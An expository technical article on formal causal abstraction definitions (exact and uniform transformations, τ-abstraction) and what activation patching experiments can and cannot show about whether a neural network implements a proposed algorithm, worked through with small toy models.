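# Formal causal abstraction relations and what each one licenses for activation patching

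## Causal models, interventions and patching

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed and a simple causal model of the same system that holds when their predictions about the effects of interventions agree. For example, one can describe a gas by tracking every molecule or by using only temperature and pressure, and the simpler description is good only if it still predicts correctly after someone heats the gas. In research on neural networks, the detailed model is the network itself, with all its units and weights, and the simple model is a human-readable algorithm.

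*Activation patching* is the experiment that connects the two. A researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites some of its activations (the numbers its internal units produce) with the values those units take on another input, and observes the output. If a candidate algorithm correctly predicted that output, what has the experiment shown about the network?

Recent papers differ, at least in tone, on what patching can establish. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as a way to make "definitive causal claims", in contrast to methods that only find correlations. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a way of locating an algorithm's variables inside a network, says more cautiously that a high rate of correct predictions supports the proposed match on the pairs of inputs tested, but does not by itself establish an exact or a constructive abstraction (two of the formal relations).

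These positions are compatible. If overwriting an activation changes the output, then the activation has a causal effect on the output in that run, and concluding this requires no theory of abstraction. The claim that the network carries out the algorithm is much stronger. Making it precise requires specifying which parts of the network correspond to which parts of the algorithm, and under which interventions the two must agree. There is more than one reasonable way to do this. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, observe that the field has no unified formalism and no consensus on which of several closely related notions suits which situation.

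### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* is a set of variables, some of which have equations that give their values from other variables. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, call the variables with equations *endogenous* and those without *exogenous*. Something outside the model fixes the values of the exogenous variables, and one assignment of values to all of them is a *context*. As long as no variable depends on itself through a loop, a context determines exactly one value for each endogenous variable, which can be found by working through the equations in order.

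*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two light bulbs in a room with a window. The variables $B_1$ and $B_2$ record whether each bulb is lit, and $L$ records whether there is light in the room. The equation for $L$ is $L = \mathrm{OR}(B_1, B_2, E_3)$, where the exogenous variable $E_3$ represents daylight.

An *intervention* replaces the equations for one or more variables with chosen values and leaves every other equation unchanged. Unscrewing the first bulb is the intervention $B_1 \leftarrow 0$. Interventions affect only downstream variables, which makes intervening different from observing. Somebody who sees that the room is dark can infer that both bulbs are off, but forcing $L$ to 0 in the model does not switch off either bulb, because the equations for $B_1$ and $B_2$ are still in place.

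The people in this story can unscrew bulbs but cannot reach the light switch, and there are no curtains. The model therefore has four *allowed interventions*: do nothing, remove one bulb, remove the other, or remove both. Beckers and Halpern describe allowed interventions as those we care about "for some reason or other". That vagueness matters a good deal for networks, though not for a room with two bulbs, because two models can match on every intervention in a short list but differ on some in a longer one.

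### A network as a causal model

A neural network is easy to turn into a causal model. Each unit becomes a variable, and the weights and activation function that compute the unit's value become its equation. The input is the context. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) instead give the input units placeholder equations and treat feeding in an input as an intervention that overwrites them. They note that other authors call these variables exogenous. The examples below treat the inputs as exogenous, but either choice gives the same numbers.

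Rubenstein and colleagues let the exogenous variables be random, so each intervention yields a probability distribution over outcomes. Geiger and colleagues leave out probability because a network with fixed weights yields one outcome per input. They also point out that networks are an unusual subject for causal inference. With weather or an economy, much of the difficulty is that nobody can measure or set the small-scale variables. With a network, anyone who has the weights can read and set every one of these variables exactly, so in a sense the low-level causal facts are already known. Researchers still lack a description of them that a person can follow.

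The algorithm becomes a causal model in the same way, with one variable for each intermediate result. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, represents both its hypotheses and the network this way. Once both are causal models, one can make the same change to each and compare the results. The network is called the *low-level model* and the algorithm the *high-level model*.

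### The example network

Geiger, Lu and colleagues introduced their version of the method with a network that adds three digits, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The network below is a smaller relative of it, with one extra feature that will cause trouble. Its inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, and it has three hidden units and an output:

$$L_S = a + b, \qquad R = a + b, \qquad L_T = a + b + c, \qquad o = L_T + L_S - R.$$

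The unit $R$ is a second copy of $L_S$. $L_T$ gets its value directly from the three inputs, with no connection from $L_S$. All four units are weighted sums, so this is a linear network with one hidden layer.

The proposed high-level model adds the numbers in two steps:

$$S = a + b, \qquad T = S + c, \qquad O = T.$$

Comparing the models requires an *alignment*, which assigns each high-level variable a separate group of neurons and a map from the group's activations to the variable's values. Here each group is a single neuron. The alignment pairs $S$ with $L_S$, $T$ with $L_T$ and $O$ with $o$, and every map is the identity. $R$ is an *unaligned neuron*, meaning that it corresponds to no variable in the algorithm.

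Some definitions are sensitive to the ranges of the variables. $L_S$, $R$ and $S$ take values from 0 to 2, and $L_T$ and $T$ from 0 to 3. In ordinary runs $o$ also stays between 0 and 3, but interventions can set the hidden units independently of one another, and then $o$ can be anything from −2 to 5. $O$ has the same range of −2 to 5, but it takes only some of these values unless an intervention sets $O$ itself.

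The two models agree on all eight inputs. $L_S$ equals $S$, $L_T$ equals $T$, and the output is $a+b+c$ at both levels, because $L_S$ and $R$ are equal and cancel. A *probe*, a small model trained to read information off a network's activations, could not distinguish $L_S$ from $R$, because both always hold $a+b$. We also can't tell from ordinary runs whether the network uses $L_S$ for anything, so finding out requires an intervention.

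### The interchange intervention

An *interchange intervention* runs the network on a base input while setting some activations to the values they take on a source input. It has four steps.

1. Run the network on the *base* input and record the output.
2. Run it on the *source* input and record the activations of the chosen units.
3. Start the base run again, and fix the chosen units at the recorded source values in place of their equations.
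4. Let the rest of the run finish, so that everything downstream of the chosen units uses the new values, and read the output.

One then performs the same operation on the aligned variable in the high-level model, with the same base and source, and compares the two models' outputs. The operation can also use several sources at once, each supplying values for its own set of units.

With base $(1,0,1)$ and source $(1,1,0)$, patching $L_S$ changes its value in the base run from 1 to its source value, $1 + 1 = 2$. The other hidden units do not depend on $L_S$, so $R$ stays at 1 and $L_T$ stays at 2, and the output is $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$. In the algorithm, changing $S$ from 1 to 2 gives $T = 2 + 1 = 3$ and $O = 3$.

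| Run | $L_S$ | $R$ | $L_T$ | $o$ | $S$ | $T$ | $O$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base $(1,0,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Source $(1,1,0)$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Base with the patch | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The algorithm correctly predicts the patched network's output. The base and source inputs both give 2 without patching, and the patched output is a different number, so the network did not simply repeat the answer from either run.

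The patch also put the network in a state that no input can produce, with $L_S = 2$ and $R = 1$, although some inputs do produce $L_S = 2$. This can happen with patching in general, because the patched values come from real runs but their combination with the unpatched activations may not occur in any run.

Activation patching and interchange intervention are mostly two names for the same operation. *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the terms as synonyms, along with "causal tracing", and describes a common set-up in which the base is a corrupted input, the source is a clean one, and the researcher checks whether the patch restores the correct output. Geiger and colleagues also propose using "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" interchangeably, but they warn that usage varies. Some authors extend "activation patching" to ablation, which removes an activation's contribution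 instead of importing a value from another run, and some extend it to arbitrary transformations of the activations. The two also differ in purpose. Checking whether a patch restores an answer requires no high-level model, only a notion of the correct answer, whereas an interchange intervention in the sense needed here has a counterpart on an algorithm, which determines the number to expect.

### Two routes that have to meet

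The definitions of abstraction all rely on two maps. The *state map*, written $\tau$ (tau), takes each state of the low-level model to a state of the high-level model. In the example, the alignment supplies a state map that drops $R$ and sends $(L_S, R, L_T, o)$ to $(S, T, O) = (L_S, L_T, o)$. The *intervention map*, written $\omega$ (omega), takes a low-level intervention to the high-level intervention it counts as. The natural choice maps $L_S \leftarrow 2$ to $S \leftarrow 2$.

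There are two ways to get a high-level state from a low-level intervention $i$. One can intervene on the network, run it, and map the resulting state to the high level, or one can map $i$ to a high-level intervention and run the algorithm under it. Both routes must give the same high-level state for every allowed intervention, in which case the diagram *commutes*.

```
high-level intervention ω(i) ---- run the algorithm ---->  high-level state
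            ^                                                     ^
            |                                                     |
            |  ω                                                  |  τ
            |                                                     |
low-level intervention i     ---- run the network ------>  low-level state
```

Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example in which the routes do not meet. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and ran trials with diets that raised or lowered it, but the results were contradictory. Total cholesterol is the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL, and according to the consensus that Rubenstein and colleagues cite, LDL is harmful and HDL protective. A diet that raises LDL and a diet that raises HDL can therefore count as the same intervention on the total while having opposite effects on the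 heart. No equation from total cholesterol to heart disease can predict both effects, so the simple model is wrong about interventions and is not a coarser version of the true one.

For a network, an abstraction claim depends on whether $\tau$ must come from an alignment or may be any function, and whether $\omega$ may be chosen freely or is determined by $\tau$. It also depends on how we treat an intervention such as $R \leftarrow 0$, which has no obvious counterpart in the algorithm. We could exclude this intervention, but then the result would not cover $R$. *Arithmetic in the Wild* narrows the scope further by defining abstraction relative to a dataset of input pairs, so the models need to agree only on those pairs.

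The usual summary of patching experiments is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of tested swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that this score uses only the high-level model's output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. The patch above counts as a success by this score, even though the alignment pairs $L_T$ with $T$ and the last row of the table has 2 for $L_T$ and 3 for $T$.

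This kind of mismatch cannot arise in the original adding example, where Geiger and colleagues patch the sum of the first two digits. With base $(1,2,3)$ and source $(4,5,6)$, the algorithm predicts $4+5+3 = 12$, and the test checks whether the network also outputs 12. They conclude that if the outputs match for every base and source, and the corresponding test succeeds for the unit that carries the third digit, then the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. In their algorithm the partial sum feeds only the final output, so once the outputs agree there is nothing else downstream to check. The small network here has $T$ between the partial sum and the output. Whether the two-step algorithm is still an abstraction of this network depends on which $\tau$, $\omega$ and interventions a definition permits.

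### Where the definitions came from

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues trace the idea of merging many small variables into a few large ones back at least to work by Iwasaki and Simon in 1994. The current line of definitions starts with Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017. Their *exact transformation* is the commuting requirement stated for probability distributions. They developed it for models with some variables left out, models that average over many small variables, and models of the resting state of a process that changes over time, rather than for explaining neural networks.

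Beckers and Halpern thought this relation was far too permissive. Their 2019 AAAI paper gives examples of intuitively very different models that are exact transformations of each other. It then tightens the definition in stages. Under *τ-abstraction*, the state map determines the intervention map. The stricter *constructive abstraction* also requires the state map to act separately on disjoint groups of variables. They expected the constructive version to be the most useful in practice.

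In 2021, Geiger, Lu and colleagues at Stanford applied that version to neural networks, along with the interchange intervention, which Geiger had used with other co-authors the year before. Besides the adding example, they tested language models on a logic-heavy inference task. A classifier built on the language model BERT reached 88.5% accuracy, and a BiLSTM, an older type of network, reached 46.3%. For each variable of a hand-written logical algorithm and each candidate location in the network, they sampled 1,000 examples and ran the swap for all one million ordered pairs. No location passed on every pair, and they had not expected any to. BERT matched the algorithm on sizeable subsets of the examples for almost all variables, while the BiLSTM matched it only on much smaller subsets.

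The longer theoretical treatment followed in 2023, and its journal version, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues' *Causal Abstraction*, came out in May 2025. *Causal Abstraction* extends the definitions to features spread over many neurons, adds graded versions for approximate matches, and describes many interpretability methods, including activation patching, in the same terms. Lorenz and Tull have since named a relation much closer to what patching tests directly. Their *interchange abstraction* is the constructive condition restricted to values that the network itself produces on some input. They present it as the weaker notion, for cases where nobody can check the other values.

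## Exact and uniform transformations

Exact transformation, the first definition, requires two models with random inputs to give matching probability distributions under every allowed intervention, including the *null intervention*, which changes nothing. This test makes sense for a clinical trial, where nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. But we can run a network on the same input as often as we like, and for networks the test is too easy to pass.

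### The definition

Let $P_L^{\,i}$ be the distribution over low-level states under the intervention $i$, and $P_H^{\,j}$ the distribution over high-level states under the intervention $j$. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level model under the state map $\tau$ if there is a surjective, order-preserving intervention map $\omega$ such that

$$\tau(P_L^{\,i}) = P_H^{\,\omega(i)} \quad \text{for every allowed low-level intervention } i.$$

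This equation requires the two routes to give the same distribution over complete high-level states. On the left-hand side, the probability of a high-level state is the total probability of the low-level states that $\tau$ maps to it. Because a complete state includes the intermediate variables, the models must agree on the joint distribution of those variables and the output, not only on the distribution of the output.

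*Surjective* means that every allowed high-level intervention is $\omega(i)$ for at least one low-level intervention $i$. Without this condition, the high-level model could contain interventions that no one can carry out.

Interventions are partially ordered. An intervention $i$ comes before $j$ if $j$ makes every assignment that $i$ makes, and possibly others. In the example network, $L_S \leftarrow 2$ comes before the joint intervention $L_S \leftarrow 2, L_T \leftarrow 3$, while $L_S \leftarrow 2$ and $L_S \leftarrow 1$ are unordered. The map $\omega$ is *order-preserving* if $\omega(i)$ comes before or equals $\omega(j)$ whenever $i$ comes before $j$.

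Rubenstein and colleagues regard order preservation as one of their core ideas, and they give an example that lacks it. The low-level model has $X_1 = 1$, a random $X_2$, and $X_3 = X_1 + X_2 + \text{noise}$. The state map keeps $Y_1 = X_1 + X_2$ and $Y_2 = X_3$. Setting $X_2$ to 0 makes the sum 1, so $\omega$ can send this intervention to $Y_1 \leftarrow 1$. Setting both $X_1$ and $X_2$ to 0 makes the sum 0, so $\omega$ can send that to $Y_1 \leftarrow 0$. All the distributions match. But the second low-level intervention just sets one more variable than the first, whereas their high-level counterparts contradict each other. An order-preserving map rules this out, so a researcher who adds a second patch to a first can also reason about the addition in the high-level model.

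### What it was built for

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that three common ways of simplifying a model are exact transformations.

The simplest exact transformation is *marginalisation*, or leaving variables out. One can drop variables that affect nothing else. In a model without loops, one can also drop variables that no allowed intervention sets, if the remaining equations account for their effects.

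Averaging needs more care. Suppose that $n$ causes $W_j$ affect $m$ variables $Z_i$ through $Z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_j + F_i$, where $F_i$ is noise, and the high-level model keeps only the two averages. This works if every column of the matrix $A$ has the same sum $a$, so that each cause has the same total effect. It then makes no difference which cause moved, and

$$\bar Z = \frac{an}{m}\,\bar W + \bar F.$$

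The correct coefficient is $an/m$, as Beckers and Halpern give it, not the $a/m$ printed in the original theorem. Total cholesterol violates the column condition because its two components have opposite effects on the heart. The allowed interventions here set all the $W$s at once, all the $Z$s at once, or both. Setting $W_1$ alone would shift the distribution of $\bar W$ without making $\bar W$ constant, and no intervention in the high-level model does that.

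The third case is a process that settles to a limit. If $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + e$, with the same random $e$ at every step, then $x$ approaches $2e$. The state map sends the trajectory to its limit, and the high-level model is $Y = 2E$. The allowed interventions hold a variable at one value for all time. When several variables influence one another, the high-level model can contain loops even though the step-by-step model has none.

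The list of allowed interventions is essential in all three cases, and Rubenstein and colleagues warn that longer lists would break the exactness. It is also essential in the example network. Under the earlier alignment and its natural intervention map, with inputs drawn at random, the two-step algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if the allowed interventions set only $L_T$, $o$ or both. Also allowing interventions on $L_S$ can make the transformation inexact. After $L_S \leftarrow 2$, the network's state maps to $(S, T, O) = (2,\; a+b+c,\; c+2)$, while the algorithm under $S \leftarrow 2$ gives $(2,\; c+2,\; c+2)$. These distributions are equal only if $a + b = 2$ on every input with positive probability.

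That exception is a bit worrying, since the algorithm passes on a test set where $a$ and $b$ are always 1 and the only intervention on $L_S$ is $L_S \leftarrow 2$. It passes because the patch writes in the value that was already there.

Alternatively, one can drop $T$ from the algorithm, leaving $S = a + b$ and $O = S + c$. The mapped state after $L_S \leftarrow 2$ is then $(2,\; c+2)$ at both levels for every input. So the network supports a claim about $S$ and the output under interventions on $L_S$, as long as the claim does not involve $T$.

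### Unrelated models that pass

Beckers and Halpern show that any two causal models can be made exact transformations of each other, even if they describe unrelated systems. This happens when each model gives one context probability 1 and allows only the null intervention, and the state map from each model sends every state to the single state that the other model reaches in its chosen context. Each direction then has only one equation to check, and both sides of that equation put probability 1 on the same state. The definition does not constrain what a high-level model does in contexts of probability zero or under interventions that are not on the list of allowed interventions.

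One might hope to avoid this with varied inputs and a longer list of interventions. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give an example with both. An alarm responds to an earthquake $E$ or to smoke $S$, and noise reverses it half the time:

$$A = (E \lor S) \oplus U_A.$$

$\oplus$ is XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and $E$, $S$ and $U_A$ are independent fair coins. The state map merges $E$ and $S$ into a single variable $D = E \lor S$, for "disaster", and leaves the alarm unchanged. The allowed interventions include most ways of setting the three variables, but not setting only $E$ or only $S$ to 0, because $D$ would then still depend on the other.

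The natural high-level model, with $A_H = D \oplus U_A$, is an exact transformation. But so is a model with $A_H = U_A$, in which disasters have no effect on the alarm. The two models give the same distributions because the noise is a fair coin, so the alarm rings with probability one half whether or not there is a disaster.

If only the null intervention is allowed, the state map can be nearly arbitrary as well. The eight low-level states are equally likely, and the model without a causal link gives its four states the probabilities 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. Any of the 1,120 state maps that send three, three, one and one of the low-level states to these four, respectively, passes the test. One of the maps Xia and Bareinboim mention uses the smoke variable to set the value of the high-level alarm.

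### A coin and a switch

A smaller example isolates the role of the input distribution. The low-level model has one random input $x$, a fair coin, and two variables:

$$H = 0, \qquad o = x \oplus H.$$

$H$ is a switch that is normally off. When it is on, it reverses the output. The high-level model has the same input, with

$$K = 0, \qquad O = x.$$

Here $K$ has no effect. The state map sends $H$ to $K$ and $o$ to $O$ without changing their values, and the intervention map does the same for interventions.

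| $x$ | $o$, nothing set | $o$ with $H \leftarrow 1$ | $O$, nothing set | $O$ with $K \leftarrow 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Turning on the switch changes the output on every input, but the output is still 1 half the time, as in every column of the table, so the equation holds for $H \leftarrow 1$. It also holds for every other intervention on $H$, on $o$ or on both. The high-level model is therefore an exact transformation with all interventions allowed and with the most obvious state and intervention maps. Turning on the switch leaves the output distribution unchanged only because the coin is fair.

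Other formalisms based on distributions have the same limitation. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) uses *causal spaces*, which consist of a probability distribution and a rule for how that distribution changes when one fixes some of the variables. The two coin models are the same causal space over the switch and the output.

### Uniform transformations

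Beckers and Halpern respond by removing the choice of distribution. With $\tau$ and $\omega$ fixed, the high-level model is a *uniform transformation* of the low-level model if, for every probability distribution over low-level contexts, some distribution over high-level contexts makes the transformation exact.

The coin example fails this test whenever the coin is biased. Let $x = 1$ with probability 0.9. With no intervention, $o$ is 1 with probability 0.9, so the high-level coin must have the same bias. After $H \leftarrow 1$, $o$ is 1 with probability 0.1, but $O$ does not depend on $K$, so it is still 1 with probability 0.9. No single distribution over the high-level input can produce both probabilities for $o$.

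Checking every distribution would be tedious. Fortunately, Beckers and Halpern prove that uniformity is equivalent to a condition with no probabilities in it. Write $M(u, i)$ for the state that a model reaches in context $u$ under intervention $i$. The transformation is uniform exactly when there is a map $\tau_U$ from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that

$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega(i)\big)$$

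for every low-level context $u$ and every allowed intervention $i$. They call such a map *compatible* with $\tau$.

One direction of the proof is easy. If a compatible map exists, one can take any distribution over low-level contexts and move it to the high level with $\tau_U$, and the two sides then agree context by context. For the other direction, put probability 1 on a single low-level context $u$. Every intervention now has a certain outcome. Uniformity supplies a distribution over high-level contexts under which the matching outcome has probability 1 for each intervention. As long as there are only countably many allowed interventions, some single high-level context gives the right outcome for all of them, and $\tau_U$ can send $u$ there. (A network that runs in ordinary computer arithmetic has only finitely many interventions, so the restriction does no harm.)

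The condition is strong mainly because it requires one $\tau_U$ for all interventions. In the coin example, the low-level context $x = 0$ gives $o = 0$ without an intervention, so $\tau_U$ must map it to the high-level context $x = 0$. Under the intervention $H \leftarrow 1$, the same low-level context gives $o = 1$, so $\tau_U$ would also have to map it to the high-level context $x = 1$, which a single function cannot do.

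The high-level model whose alarm has no causal link fails in the same way. With $U_A = 0$, the real alarm is silent when there is neither earthquake nor smoke and rings when there is an earthquake, but this model's alarm does the same thing in both cases. The natural model passes with the context map given by Xia and Bareinboim, which merges the sources of $E$ and $S$ with an OR and leaves the noise unchanged.

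For the example network, the test set with $a = b = 1$ no longer helps, because a uniform transformation must hold for every distribution over the eight inputs. The two-step algorithm is a uniform transformation when the interventions set only $L_T$ and $o$. The version without $T$ is also one when the interventions set only $L_S$ and $o$. In both cases the compatible map sends each input to itself.

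Uniformity admits some cases it should exclude. The two unrelated models from before are uniform transformations of each other under that example's constant state maps, although Beckers and Halpern write that they are not. Mapping every low-level context to the one chosen high-level context satisfies the condition. Their later definition of τ-abstraction excludes the example by also requiring that $\tau$ reach every high-level state.

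### What average patching effects support

Strictly speaking, an interchange intervention would never discover the switch in the coin example, because $H$ is 0 on every input and no source run can supply a 1. A small change makes the example relevant to patching. Give both models a second fair coin $y$, independent of $x$. The network and the proposed algorithm are now

$$H = y, \quad o = x \oplus H \qquad\text{and}\qquad K = y, \quad O = x \oplus y.$$

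The algorithm is right about every ordinary run but wrong about the mechanism, since its output bypasses $K$. If a researcher patches $H$ with its value from a source input, the output is 1 half the time, as the algorithm predicts. The same is true for each value of the patch separately. The algorithm is again an exact transformation of the network.

A run-by-run comparison of the four inputs covers sixteen ordered pairs of base and source. In the eight pairs where the two inputs have the same $y$, the patch changes nothing and the models agree. In the other eight, the patch reverses the network's output but not the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 50%, even though the averages match perfectly.

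So a match between average effects supports a claim about a population. If the distributions agree for a given list of patches, the algorithm predicts how often each outcome occurs under those patches, for inputs drawn in the same way. It may not correctly predict what a patch does to a particular input, or even to a subgroup of inputs. In the first coin example, among inputs with $x = 1$, turning on the switch changes the output from always 1 to always 0. A null result on average also does not show that a component is inactive.

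Suppose a network is correct on a fraction $p$ of inputs before a patch and $q$ after it. The fraction of inputs on which correctness changed is at least $|p - q|$ and at most the smaller of $p + q$ and $2 - p - q$. With $p = q = 0.5$, it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With $p = q = 0.95$, it is at most 10%. An unchanged average is therefore fairly good evidence of inactivity when accuracy is close to 100%, but nearly worthless when accuracy is close to 50%. Even when accuracy is high, it is evidence only about correctness, since the patch may have replaced one wrong answer with another.

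Xia and Bareinboim describe the limitation in terms of the *ladder of causation*, which separates questions about what one observes, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened to the same case under a different intervention. Exact transformations constrain the first two levels but not the third, the counterfactual level. Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have not discussed counterfactual reasoning. Counterfactual questions are hard to answer in medicine because each patient took either the drug or the placebo, but a network can be run again on the same input. Researchers who patch have usually done both runs before they compute an average, so they can report the run-by-run comparison with almost no extra work.

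### One name for two requirements

In their journal paper of 2025, Geiger and colleagues also use the name "exact transformation", but their condition is

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(i)}\big),$$

where $M$ and $M^*$ are the low-level and high-level models, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the states that satisfy a model's equations after the intervention (for a network without loops, exactly one state). Besides leaving out probabilities, this version covers a broader class of interventions, including ones that compute a variable's new equation from its old one (for example, by negating the result) instead of fixing the variable at a constant.

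Since Geiger and colleagues treat feeding in an input as an intervention, the allowed interventions normally include every input, alone and in combination with every patch, so the two models have to agree on every run. The coin example fails this test because setting $x$ to 0 and $H$ to 1 gives $o = 1$, while the corresponding high-level intervention gives $O = 0$. Order preservation keeps the inputs matched, as the context map does in a uniform transformation. If $\omega$ sends a low-level input to some high-level input, it must send that input plus a patch to the same high-level input, possibly with other interventions added. It cannot switch to a different high-level input to make the models agree on a patched run.

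The extra strength depends on allowing interventions that set the inputs. If the allowed interventions set only hidden units, the equation compares the models on only one default input.

Another difference, which Geiger and colleagues consider inessential, is that the original definition requires only that some suitable $\omega$ exists, whereas theirs tests a particular pair of $\tau$ and $\omega$. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) varies the definition further by starting from the probabilistic version and allowing an average error between the two sides. Lorenz and Tull apply the name to a broad family of abstractions that map specific low-level interventions to the high level. Calling an algorithm an exact transformation of a network could therefore mean that the two agree on every input, or only on average.

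## Tau-abstraction, in which the state map fixes the interventions

A uniform transformation must hold for every input distribution, but it still lets a researcher choose the intervention map $\omega$ separately from the state map $\tau$. Beckers and Halpern use two tiny models to show how much choosing $\omega$ separately can obscure differences between models.

Both models have two binary variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The first is a causal chain in which $X_2$ copies $X_1$. In the second, each variable has its own exogenous source and neither affects the other. The allowed interventions on the chain set $X_1$, and those on the independent model set both variables to the same value. Let $\tau$ be the identity, and let $\omega$ map $X_1 \leftarrow 1$ in the chain to $(X_1, X_2) \leftarrow (1, 1)$ in the independent model. Both models then end in the state $(1,1)$, the chain because $X_2$ copies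 $X_1$ and the independent model because the intervention sets both variables to 1. The reverse direction works too, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other, even though $X_1$ causes $X_2$ only in the chain.

The maps $\tau$ and $\omega$ are inconsistent. Under $\tau$, $X_1$ is the same variable in both models, but $\omega$ turns setting $X_1$ into setting two variables. A researcher could cheat in the same way by patching one neuron in the network and overwriting both the aligned variable and the output in the algorithm.

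A second example shows a problem that remains even with a sensible $\omega$. Any low-level model can be turned into a "high-level" one by adding a binary variable $X^*$ that affects all the others. When $X^* = 1$, the equations are the original ones, and when $X^* = 0$, they can be anything. The state map copies the low-level state and adds $X^* = 1$. This is a uniform transformation, since one can always give $X^* = 0$ probability zero. For a network that adds, the result could be an algorithm that adds when $X^* = 1$ and multiplies when $X^* = 0$. No patch could count against the multiplication part, because $\tau$ never produces a state with $X^* = 0$. Beckers and Halpern object that the high level is now more detailed than the low level, and they rule this out by requiring $\tau$ to be surjective, so that every high-level state comes from some low-level state.

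### Deriving the intervention map

Their remedy for the first example is to compute $\omega$ from $\tau$. For an intervention $X \leftarrow x$, where $X$ may be several variables, let $\mathrm{Rst}(V_L, x)$ be the set of all low-level states in which $X$ has the value $x$. The derived intervention map $\omega_\tau$ is

$$\omega_\tau(X \leftarrow x) = (Y \leftarrow y) \quad\text{if}\quad \tau\big(\mathrm{Rst}(V_L, x)\big) = \mathrm{Rst}(V_H, y).$$

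In practice one proceeds as follows.

1. List every low-level state in which the chosen variables have the chosen values, whether or not the equations could ever produce it.
2. Apply $\tau$ to each of these states.
3. Check whether the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain variables have certain values and all the others are free. If so, the intervention counts as setting those variables. If not, it has no counterpart.

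In Beckers and Halpern's voting example, some low-level interventions have no high-level counterpart. The low-level model has 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only the number of yes votes in each group. Forcing one voter to vote yes restricts that group's total to between 1 and 33. A high-level intervention either fixes a total or leaves it free to range from 0 to 33, so none matches this one. Setting all 33 votes in a group does have a counterpart because it fixes the group's total.

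For the example network, we again use the smaller algorithm, which omits $T$ and computes $S = a + b$ and $O = S + c$. The state map keeps $L_S$ and $o$ and drops $R$ and $L_T$.

| Intervention on the network | High-level states left open | Counts as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $L_S \leftarrow 2$ | $S = 2$, any $O$ | $S \leftarrow 2$ |
| $o \leftarrow 4$ | any $S$, $O = 4$ | $O \leftarrow 4$ |
| $L_S \leftarrow 2,\ L_T \leftarrow 3$ | $S = 2$, any $O$ | $S \leftarrow 2$ |
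| $L_T \leftarrow 3$ | all | the null intervention |
| $R \leftarrow 0$ | all | the null intervention |

The rule uses only $\tau$ and the ranges of the variables, not the equations, so the fact that $L_T$ feeds the output does not affect the fourth row.

Order preservation now follows automatically, because setting additional variables can only shrink the set of low-level states, and therefore the set of high-level states. A smaller set of this kind has the same variables fixed and perhaps more. But the rule depends on interventions that hold variables at constants. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) considers interventions that replace one equation with another, and finds that when the high-level model allows these, one low-level intervention can match several high-level ones.

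### The conditions

The high-level model, with its allowed interventions $I_H$, is a *τ-abstraction* of the low-level model, with its allowed interventions $I_L$, under three conditions:

1. $\tau$ is surjective.
2. There is a surjective map $\tau_U$ from low-level contexts to high-level contexts such that $\tau(M_L(u, i)) = M_H(\tau_U(u), \omega_\tau(i))$ for every context $u$ and every $i$ in $I_L$.
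3. $I_H = \omega_\tau(I_L)$, so the allowed high-level interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed low-level ones.

The second condition is the compatibility requirement for uniform transformations, with $\omega_\tau$ in place of a freely chosen map. It also excludes high-level inputs that correspond to no low-level input. It is the only one of the three conditions that involves the equations, and it is easy to omit. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition for neural networks, but its formal version lists only the first and third conditions and mentions the agreement of outcomes only in the accompanying explanation. Taken literally, that version would allow $O = S \times c$ as an abstraction of the adding network.

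The chain and the independent pair, as originally set up, do not satisfy tau-abstraction, because setting $X_1$ in the chain must map to setting $X_1$ alone in the independent model. In a given context, $X_2$ in the chain is 0 after $X_1 \leftarrow 0$ and 1 after $X_1 \leftarrow 1$, but in the independent model it has the same value after both interventions.

But suppose that each model allows only interventions that set both variables to the same value. Every run of either model then ends in $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, and the two models are τ-abstractions of each other under identity maps. Deriving $\omega$ from $\tau$ removes one free choice, but the researcher still chooses which interventions to allow.

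*Strong τ-abstraction* also removes the need to declare a list of interventions. It requires every possible high-level intervention to have a low-level counterpart, and the equation in the second condition to hold for every low-level intervention on which $\omega_\tau$ is defined. The requirement is natural, but some sensible high-level models don't meet it.

### Mass and energy

In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the low-level model describes an object by its velocity $V$, height $H$ and mass $M$, each with its own exogenous source. The high-level model has kinetic energy $K$ and potential energy $P$, and the state map is the usual physics:

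$$\tau(v, h, m) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} m v^2,\; 9.81\, m h\right).$$

Setting the mass to 2 still leaves every pair of energies possible, because velocity and height can take any value, so the rule maps $M \leftarrow 2$ to the null intervention. But if the object started with velocity, height and mass all equal to 1, this intervention changes its energies from $(0.5,\ 9.81)$ to $(1,\ 19.62)$. The high-level model would have to produce both pairs in the same context with no intervention, which it cannot do, so strong τ-abstraction fails.

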